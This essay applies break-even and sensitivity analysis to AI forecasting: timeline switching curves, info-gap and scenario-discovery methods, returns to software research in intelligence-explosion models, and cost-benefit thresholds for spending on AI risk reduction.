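Inputs that depend on each other are more likely to flip a forecast, because they tend to move toward the switching curve together. Kokotajlo's present uplift and his doubling time both rest partly on the same surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If staff have always exaggerated the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. If they have come to exaggerate it more, both inputs are wrong. Suppose the 1.25x was accurate but the later uplift was really 2x. The extra speed then doubled twice in seven months, from 0.25x to 1x, so the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of the 2 months calculated from the raw survey figures.

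With the link built in, and the later figure standing for today, the wait is

7 × log₂(19 / (U₀ − 1)) / log₂((U₀ − 1) / 0.25)

This reaches 40 months at an uplift of about 1.5x. With the doubling time held at 5 months, the switching value was 1.07x. The conclusion about 2030 still holds at 2x, but by a much smaller margin than in the one-at-a-time test.

METR draws its inputs independently, but the starting fraction and slowness are probably related. Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and effective compute grew 13-fold that year. If AI could do 50% by January 2026, the odds that it can do a given task rose fourfold, which implies a slowness of ln 13 / ln 4, or 1.9. If it could do only 25%, the odds rose by a third and the implied slowness is 8.9, more than twice the top of METR's range. A sceptic who chooses the low end of the starting fraction should therefore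 also doubt the range for slowness.

One way to account for how the inputs are related is to filter the simulations and calculate switching values from the runs that remain. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7x that month, the figure they had inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May moved the median later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than in runs that match only November's. The drawback is that filtering removes most of the runs. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% had reached 1.7x by November, so 10,000 simulations would leave fewer than 400.

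### The nearest flipping point and info-gap robustness

A map works well for two inputs but poorly for three. With more inputs, an analyst can look for the nearest flipping point, which is the point on the cutoff that takes the smallest combined change from the base case to reach. This requires a common scale for changes in different inputs, and the choice of scale can change which point is nearest.

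For Kokotajlo's forecast, one option is to count a factor of two as one unit of change for both the doubling time and the extra speed. Another is to set each input's unit by its uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks the doubling time could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the extra speed by a factor of 4 would count each of those factors as one unit. Under either option, the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measured in those units.

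| Point on the 2030 switching curve | Distance if a factor of two is one unit for both | Distance if the units are factors of 1.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x and 6.1 months | 2.34 | 1.26 |
| 1.4x and 7.2 months | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 1.8x and 8.9 months | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| 2x and 9.4 months | 0.91 | 1.56 |

With equal units, the nearest flipping point is almost entirely a change in the doubling time. With the forecaster's own units, it is close to 1.4x and 7.2 months, which puts each input within its plausible error. The second result is more useful because it identifies a combination that could easily be true. A published nearest flipping point is hard to interpret unless the analyst also gives the units.

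Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built info-gap decision theory around a closely related calculation. The theory grew out of his work on the reliability of mechanical structures (Technion, *Info-gap Theory of Decision*). The analyst starts from a best guess and draws ever larger sets of possibilities around it, without assigning probabilities to any of them (Ben-Haim 2010). A decision's robustness is the size of the largest set in which every possibility still gives an acceptable result.

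For the uplift forecast, "acceptable" can mean that Automated Coder arrives before 2030. If the doubling time and today's extra speed may both be wrong by up to the same factor, the forecast stays acceptable as long as that factor is below about 1.62. At that factor, the doubling time is 8.1 months and the extra speed is 0.62 instead of 1.

Ben-Haim designed the method for choosing between options, and the choice can depend on the result required. For example, an AI company might be comparing two security plans. If its guess about the doubling time is wrong by up to h months, the worst result is worth 10 − 2h million dollars under plan A and 6 − 0.5h million under plan B. If the company needs at least $5 million, A is more robust because it tolerates an error of 2.5 months, while B tolerates only 2. If the company needs only $3 million, it should prefer B, which tolerates an error of 6 months,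 compared with 3.5 for A.

This is Ben-Haim's answer to people who call the theory a copy of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin requires an estimate of how large the error could be. If the company thinks it could be 4 months, it would choose B under maximin, because B's worst result is 4 million and A's is 2 million. But the company needs 5 million, so Ben-Haim would have it choose A, which yields at least that much over a wider range of errors.

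Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and persistent critic of the theory, argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that its robustness model is a simple case of maximin. He also argues that the model is local, because it measures how far one can move from the best guess before the first failure and does not account for anything beyond that point. Ben-Haim denies that it is local, arguing that his sets usually grow without limit and so leave no possibility out.

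Sniedovich has the stronger argument. The sets can grow without limit, but the calculation stops at the first failure. Suppose that plan C fails only if the doubling time is between 6 and 7 months, perhaps because the milestone would then fall during a move between two sites, and plan D fails whenever it is above 8 months. From a best guess of 5 months, C has a robustness of one month and D has a robustness of three. But over a range of 2 to 20 months, C fails in only one of the 18 months, while D fails in 12. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives a similar example, in which a decision that fails over most of the possible range still ranks as the more robust.

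Ben-Haim proves that, under particular conditions, more robustness means a higher chance of success, but plan C does not meet those conditions. The choice of metric also matters here. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger's remark that this choice is likely to affect the outcome.

For a forecast like the uplift formula, using a local measure does little harm. Longer doubling times and lower uplifts always delay the milestone, so once the forecast has crossed the switching curve, moving either input further in that direction won't bring it back. The distance to the curve still depends on the base case, so two people with different base cases will calculate different distances to the same curve, and a distance calculated from a wild guess is unreliable.

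### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery avoids that dependence by mapping the flips across the whole range of every input. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the method's purpose as finding the plausible future conditions in which a policy would fail, so that decision makers can hedge against them. The analyst runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with inputs spread over their ranges and labels each run by whether the conclusion flipped. An algorithm then searches for a box, meaning a simple rule such as "doubling time at least 7 months and uplift at most 2x", that captures the flipped runs. The usual algorithm starts with the whole space and repeatedly removes a thin slice along one input, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of flips among the remaining runs.

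Robert Lempert, who developed the approach with Bryant, judges a box by its density, coverage and how easy it is to interpret. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are of interest, and coverage is the share of all interesting runs that fall inside it. A box is easy to interpret if it restricts only a few inputs.

The uplift formula is simple enough to check combinations of inputs by hand. Pairing the five uplifts from the switching curve (1.05x, 1.2x, 1.4x, 2x and 4x) with six doubling times (3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 months) gives 30 combinations, 14 of which put Automated Coder after the start of 2030.

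| Box | Runs inside | Flipped runs inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 | 14 | 47% | 100% |
| At least 7 months, at most 2x | 16 | 13 | 81% | 93% |
| At least 9 months, at most 2x | 12 | 11 | 92% | 79% |
| At least 9 months, at most 1.4x | 9 | 9 | 100% | 64% |

No box scores perfectly on both measures, because the switching curve slopes and a box has square corners. The box in the second row suits someone who wants a warning sign that rarely misses, and the one in the last row suits someone who wants a rule that is always right.

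The trade-off gets worse with more inputs. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, from the software package EMA Workbench, includes an example modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work, in which 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100%. But its coverage is only 51%, and it restricts six inputs at once, which is a lot to keep in mind.

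Density depends on which combinations the grid includes, so it isn't the probability that the conclusion fails. In the hand-worked grid, 47% of the combinations flip the conclusion, but the grid gives a doubling time of 13 months the same weight as one of 5 months, which hardly any forecaster would do. Extending the grid to doubling times of 24 months would raise that percentage without changing anyone's beliefs. The boxes show where the conclusion fails, but a reader still has to judge how likely the true values are to lie in one of them.

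Kwa's claim about 2036 in effect describes a box in which slowness and the difficulty exponent are both high. Scenario discovery would test this directly. If he is right, a box that restricts both inputs should cover nearly all the runs that arrive after 2036. The tail above a slowness of 3.6 suggests that the box would miss many of them, because at that slowness an ordinary difficulty exponent is enough to push arrival past 2036.

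## The break-even rate of return for self-accelerating AI software progress

The cutoffs so far have been dates, but a cutoff can also be the value of an input at which a model switches from one kind of behaviour to another. The best-known example in AI forecasting concerns what happens once AI does all the research on AI software. Better software would give an AI company more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, even without additional chips. Whether progress then speeds up or peters out depends on the returns to software research, r.

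r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research work done so far. "Software" covers everything that improves AI apart from more computing power. It doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, or when they improve by an equally useful amount.

### Why the switching value is 1

Doubling software once takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing the work by the workforce gives

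time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When the rate of return r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the last at r = 1.2 and 19% more at r = 0.8.

Suppose the first doubling takes one unit of time. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 10 units at r = 1, about 6.3 at r = 1.2 and about 25 at r = 0.8. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would take only 9.2 units, because each would take a fixed fraction less time than the last. This is the mathematical meaning of a "software intelligence explosion". At r = 0.8, software keeps improving indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

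The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and compete for computing power to run experiments. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for this by assuming that each doubling of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so the ratio becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The switching value is still 1 for any p, because the exponent is zero there, but a low p makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually on either side of it. At their median p of 0.3, the ten doublings take 8.6 units at r = 1.2 and 12.8 at r = 0.8.

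### How much crossing the line matters

Davidson and Houlden use other assumptions to convert these units into months. They assume that software doubles every three months before AI takes over the research, and that progress jumps by some factor, the initial speed-up, as soon as it does. Their median for this factor is 8, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. They also attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Three years of ordinary AI progress therefore equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings, and ten years equals 80 doublings.

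| r | Time to make three years of AI progress | Time to make ten years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | 37 years |
| 0.95 | 10 months | 4 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.05 | 8 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 10 months |

These figures hold r constant and ignore any limit on how good software can get. The middle column shows no jump at r = 1. Raising r from 0.95 to 1.05 changes progress from slowing to accelerating, but three years' worth of progress arrives only two months sooner. Someone preparing for a year of very fast change would prepare the same way on either side of r = 1. Ten years' worth of progress arrives more than two years sooner with the same change in r, because the differences between doubling times have had longer to add up.

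So the switching value of r depends on the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that AI will make at least three years of progress in one year. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, so fitting the required 24 doublings into 12 months means one every half month. That is six times the old pace, so the switching value of r is 1 only if the initial speed-up is 6x. With a 4x speed-up, r would have to be about 1.2. With 8x it could be as low as 0.90, and with 15x as low as 0.75.

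Limits on how far software can improve raise these break-even values. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over AI research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of AI progress. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If the limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, r loses about a quarter of its value over the first 24 doublings. If r starts at 1, the break-even initial speed-up then rises from 6x to 7.8x, slightly below their median of 8x.

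The simulations drew r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The share of that distribution above 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, which is rounded to a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates. AI made at least three years of progress in one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18%. The 58% and 57% are close by coincidence, since some runs with r below 1 make three years of progress because of a large initial speed-up, and some with r above 1 fall short because of a small one.

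### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

The median of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to one measured number.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Add: more efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Subtract: computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
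| Subtract: researchers no longer get bigger hardware that needs new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Subtract: the easier discoveries run out before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Each step has its own switching value. The second step doubles r because the authors judge that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. If it were worth only 1.67 doublings, the final r would be 1. Their evidence came from small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the experiments alone, r would be 1.02.

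The fourth step cuts r by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A cut of three-eighths, to 2.5, would bring the final figure down to 1. Few readers could say with confidence whether losing the growth in computing power reduces returns by a quarter or by three-eighths.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how much the measurements vary. The computing power needed to train an AI to a fixed standard halved every 16 months for image recognition, about every 8 months for language models, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubled every six months, partly to allow for improvements after training. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

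### Later estimates

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that these models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r in two. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress explodes only if the returns to both exceed 1, because improving efficiency alone leaves humans as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

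When software and research effort both grow at a steady pace, r is the growth rate of one divided by the growth rate of the other. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved 2.51-fold a year while staff at the leading companies has grown 2.36-fold:

returns to efficiency = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The conclusion reverses if efficiency improves more slowly than 2.36-fold a year. This would take only a very small change in the rate, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

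The returns to capability are much further from the line, at 3.45. Their formula has five inputs:

returns to capability = k × s × g / ((1 − e) × 0.86) = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86)

k describes how quickly research tasks become rarer as they get longer, s is the share of growth in AI's time horizon that comes from software, g is the growth rate of the time horizon, and e (0.61) is how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. The last input, 0.86, is again the growth of staff. k would have to fall to 0.38 to bring the result down to 1, but Tadepalli's range stops at 0.52. s and g would also have to leave their ranges, as would staff growth. e has no switching value at all, because even at its minimum of zero the returns are about 1.35.

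Yet in 15% of Tadepalli's simulations, the returns to capability are below 1. As with the timelines forecasts, two moderate changes together can reverse the conclusion even when one alone cannot. With k at 0.75 and e at 0.2, both well inside their ranges, the returns are 0.97.

Both kinds of returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

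Other estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Only the language-model range (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. A later section discusses what to conclude from a range that straddles a switching value, but part of the problem here is poor data.

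Nobody outside the companies knows how much research effort goes into AI. Company headcounts mix researchers with sales staff and leave out academics, whose published ideas the companies use. If academic research has grown more slowly, including it would lower the growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But AI now does some of the research too, and leaving that out understates the growth of effort and so overstates r.

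### The second switching value: can thinking replace computing power?

The formula with p assumes a particular relationship between researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. Economists describe this relationship with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, perhaps by designing better ones. If σ is below 1, they eventually run out of useful things to do until more results come in.

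In a made-up example, researchers and computing power matter equally at the start. The number of researchers then grows 1,024-fold while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 272-fold |

At σ = 0.5 the output can never more than double, however many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the switching value of r depends on σ, with r measured against research effort of all kinds, including computing power. If σ is above 1, the switching value is 1. If σ is exactly 1, it is 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. If σ is below 1, no value of r produces an explosion unless discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion by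 themselves.

Even the middle case raises the threshold considerably. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If that is also labour's share of research effort, r must exceed about 3, and Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is well below that. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and labour's share is a half, but their threshold stays at 1 because they have already reduced their r to allow for fixed computing power.

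To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. A company that buys much more of the cheaper input can evidently substitute it for the other. This gave a σ of 2.58. They then measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers as AI models grew. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers can't replace experiments at all.

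The two versions put σ on opposite sides of its switching value, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments that a company can run, but estimating the second version requires measuring that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

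Experiments could give a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. A still cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

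### What one more point of capability must be worth

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up research at present, whatever the reason. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points gained per 2.7-fold rise in efficiency) > 1

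They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently tripled each year, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The switching value of the middle term is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to break even, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per index point. This spreads the 4x uplift from Anthropic's staff survey over the roughly 16 points the index had gained since the company launched its coding agent (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). They think 4x is too high, which would put the real figure further below the threshold, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

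Two other switching values, for the uplift and for r, show how secure the conclusion is. Over 16 points on the index, the uplift would have to be about 12x instead of 4x. Anthropic's staff have informally claimed that much, but for newer models, and each further point raises the required uplift by 17%. The value of r would have to be about 1.8. If research effort still triples each year, that means algorithms improving sevenfold a year instead of threefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold, which is above the switching value, but research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

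### Loops beyond software

Holding hardware fixed makes r easy to interpret, but AI could also improve chip design and earn money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these feedback loops. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simple case has two technologies, software and chips. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.8%, and 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.8%. Each falls short of the 1% needed to keep accelerating alone. Now let 1% better software speed up chip research by c%, and 1% better chips speed up software research by b%. The two together accelerate if

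b × c > (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04

If b and c are equal, the switching value is 0.2. With more technologies, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of all these effects must exceed 1. A software r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion only if everything else stays fixed. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led to unlimited growth within six years.

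*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field accelerate even when no single organisation would on its own.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the standard formulas' assumption that adding researchers always speeds up progress, though by less and less. Some steps have to wait for others, so no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If there is a limit on how much work researchers can usefully do at once, an explosion also requires that limit to rise fast enough. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

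Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better tools for coordinating the agents would show how far the limit moves.

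## Break-even analysis for spending on AI risk reduction

Nobody can say with much confidence how far a safety programme will lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. It is much easier to work out how far the programme would have to lower it to be worth the money. Suppose it costs C, the country has N people, and the government values each life at V. If the programme lowers the chance of everyone's death by Δ, its benefit is Δ × N × V, which equals the cost when

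Δ = C / (N × V)

If a programme costs $1 billion and each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the break-even risk reduction Δ is about 3 in 10 million. An official who thinks the programme would lower the risk by one in a million should therefore fund it.

V is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use such figures when setting rules on roads, aircraft and pollution.

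### A cost-benefit case for a whole package

The economists' rule treats every death as certain and every benefit as immediate. Shulman and Thornley relax both assumptions in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They expect a ten-year US package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one occurs.

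The package then saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation was using, that comes to $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, and they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Each input has a break-even value:

| Input | Their cautious figure | Break-even value |
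|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.062 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $4.3 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | about 12% |
| Cost | $400 billion | $646 billion |

Their best guess for the cut in risk is 0.5 points, eight times the break-even value. The analysis is weakest in how it values lives. When a footnote instead values each healthy year saved at $100,000, the benefit drops to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit falls short of the cost unless the package cuts the risk by about 0.2 points.

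A package can also pass a break-even test when some of its parts would fail. Most of this money would go toward pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that part breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000.

This break-even analysis deliberately excludes future generations. If a government treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming harm, almost any spending would pass a cost-benefit test, and voters would not accept the taxes. The break-even value would also be near zero, which would not help officials choose between programmes.

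### How much a life is worth to the people paying

The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, twice Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure. Spending on extinction risks implies a much lower value. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid deflection to lower the chance of a collision devastating the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved. At that value, the package does not break even on the cautious assumptions. It also does not break even if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, because that would require a value of $0.87 million per life.

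Chevalier's figure is what a government paid, which may differ from what its citizens would want it to pay. She suggests that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may think extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Countries also have a reason to wait for someone else to pay, since safer AI protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The programme costs more than the $646 billion the United States would gain from it, but becomes worthwhile for the United States if other countries contribute at least $354 billion.

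Governments can also decide to change the input V or stop setting it, and the formula can't be calculated without it. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths prevented by its limits on two air pollutants.

### Jones's model of the best budget

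A break-even value shows whether a budget is worth spending, but not how big the budget should be. In earlier work, the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should be spent on making it safer.

In his model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years. Without any spending the chance is δ₀. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. Effectiveness, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. If people spend a share s of GDP throughout the period, the remaining risk is

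δ(s) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αs)), where α = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. The average American would have about three-quarters of their remaining life left in ten years' time, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so the figure falls to about 120. The best share then solves

e^(αs) = α × φ × δ₀ × 120 × (1 − s)²

The last term accounts for people missing each dollar more as they give up more of their income. In the base case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the period is ten years. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk cuts the budget to 8.3%. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the budget to 29.5%.

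At s = 0 the left side is 1. Spending anything is therefore worthwhile only if

−T × ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 120 > 1

The base case scores 4.2. When only one input changes at a time, the best budget falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%, an effectiveness of 0.15 or a removable share of 0.12.

Jones gives a simpler test, in which ξ replaces −ln(1 − ξ). The base case then scores 3, and the switching value of the risk rises from 0.24% to 0.33%. At a risk of 0.3%, optimal spending is zero under the simpler test but about 2.5% of GDP under the full equation. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), so the two results differ by over $700 billion a year.

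### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The formula at the start of this section provides a check on the 15.8%. Spending that share for ten years costs each person nearly 1.6 years of consumption, or about $88,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model's optimal budget therefore costs nearly three times as much as the risk reduction is worth.

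The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he works out how much risk it removes. On the cost side, he compares the yearly share with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, so he charges for only one year. His introduction does it correctly, by spreading what people would pay over the ten or twenty years before the risk arrives. Charging for every year cancels the T in the test:

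−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 120 > 1

The base case now scores 0.42, and the best budget is zero.

| Input | Base case | Switching value, Jones's equation | Switching value, his simpler test | Switching value, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.4% |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | none |
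| Value of a life | $10 million | $2.4 million | $3.3 million | $24 million |

In the middle two columns, spending stops being worthwhile when an input falls below the value shown. In the last column, spending becomes worthwhile when an input rises above the value shown. The removable share has no switching value in that column, because even removing all of a 1% risk would not justify spending the first dollar.

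Jones's broader conclusion holds for readers who think the risk is well above 1%. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, with the spending counted in every year, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year.

### Why the mean matters more than the median

Jones also ran 10 million simulations. For each one, he drew at random a risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share between 0 and 1, an effectiveness between 0 and 0.99, a value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and a period between 5 and 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

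The unit problem affects these figures too. With the value of life and the period at their base-case values, Jones's test gives zero spending in about a third of cases, averaged over the other three ranges, in line with his simulations. Counting the cost of all ten years raises that share to about four-fifths.

A government could not decide whether to spend from the share of runs alone, even if that share were correct. It has to set one budget before it knows which run resembles the real world, and the worst runs may matter far more than the typical one. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000. The median benefit is zero, but the mean is a risk reduction of one in a million, more than three times the break-even value, so the programme is worth funding. It is sensible to report a median for a forecast date,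 but a median benefit ignores the size of the rare successes that justify most safety spending.

The same reasoning gives a better switching value for Jones's model. The mean of −ln(1 − ξ) over his range for ξ is 0.95, compared with 0.69 at the base-case value, because a few very effective programmes raise the mean. For a single budget set in advance, with all ten years charged, the first dollar is worth spending if the mean estimate of the risk exceeds about 1.75%, rather than 2.4%. The mean is 1% in Jones's main range, below this threshold, and 5% in his higher range, well above it.

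### Programmes that may finish too late

In Jones's model, money spent at any time in the period is equally useful. Real programmes often take years to produce anything. If a programme needs L years and is useless when dangerous AI arrives sooner, it breaks even when

chance that AI arrives after L years = cost / benefit if finished in time

A hypothetical plan to train safety researchers costs $1 billion, starts in January 2027 and takes effect three years later. If it takes effect before AI arrives, it lowers AI risk by one in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion. The plan is worth its cost only if the chance that AI arrives after January 2030 exceeds 1/3.4, or about 29%.

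The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for Automated Coder can serve as a proxy for the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland gave about a 50% chance that Automated Coder arrives after January 2030, Halstead 40% and Kokotajlo a little over 10%. With the same costs and benefits, Lifland and Halstead would fund the plan but Kokotajlo would not. In the uplift model, the switching value of the doubling time for that date was 9.4 months, so someone who shares Kokotajlo's other inputs should fund the plan only if they think there is at least a 29% chance that the doubling time is longer.

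Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. By his forecast, a plan that finished by then would have a 50% chance of being in time, so he could justify spending over four times as much on it for the same benefit.

The break-even chance is lower if an unfinished programme would still deliver some of its benefit. If it would deliver a fraction v, the chance of a late arrival only has to exceed (cost/benefit − v) / (1 − v). With v at a quarter, the break-even chance drops from 29% to 6%, and the plan would be worth funding on Kokotajlo's forecast too. An early cohort of trained researchers might easily be worth a quarter of the full benefit, but a half-built secure data centre might be worth nothing. The date that matters may also come some time after Automated Coder, which would give slow programmes longer to finish.

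### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Safety work also needs computing power, which an AI company has to take from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it should come from paying customers or from research that makes AI more capable, and compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from research delays both better models and the computing power that the research will free up when it finishes.

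In the base case, research has 50% of the computing power, customers have 45% and safety has 5%. If customers can use everything that research releases at the end, delay loses a lot of value, and taking computing power for safety from customers loses less than taking it from research. Research becomes the better source when its share exceeds 64%.

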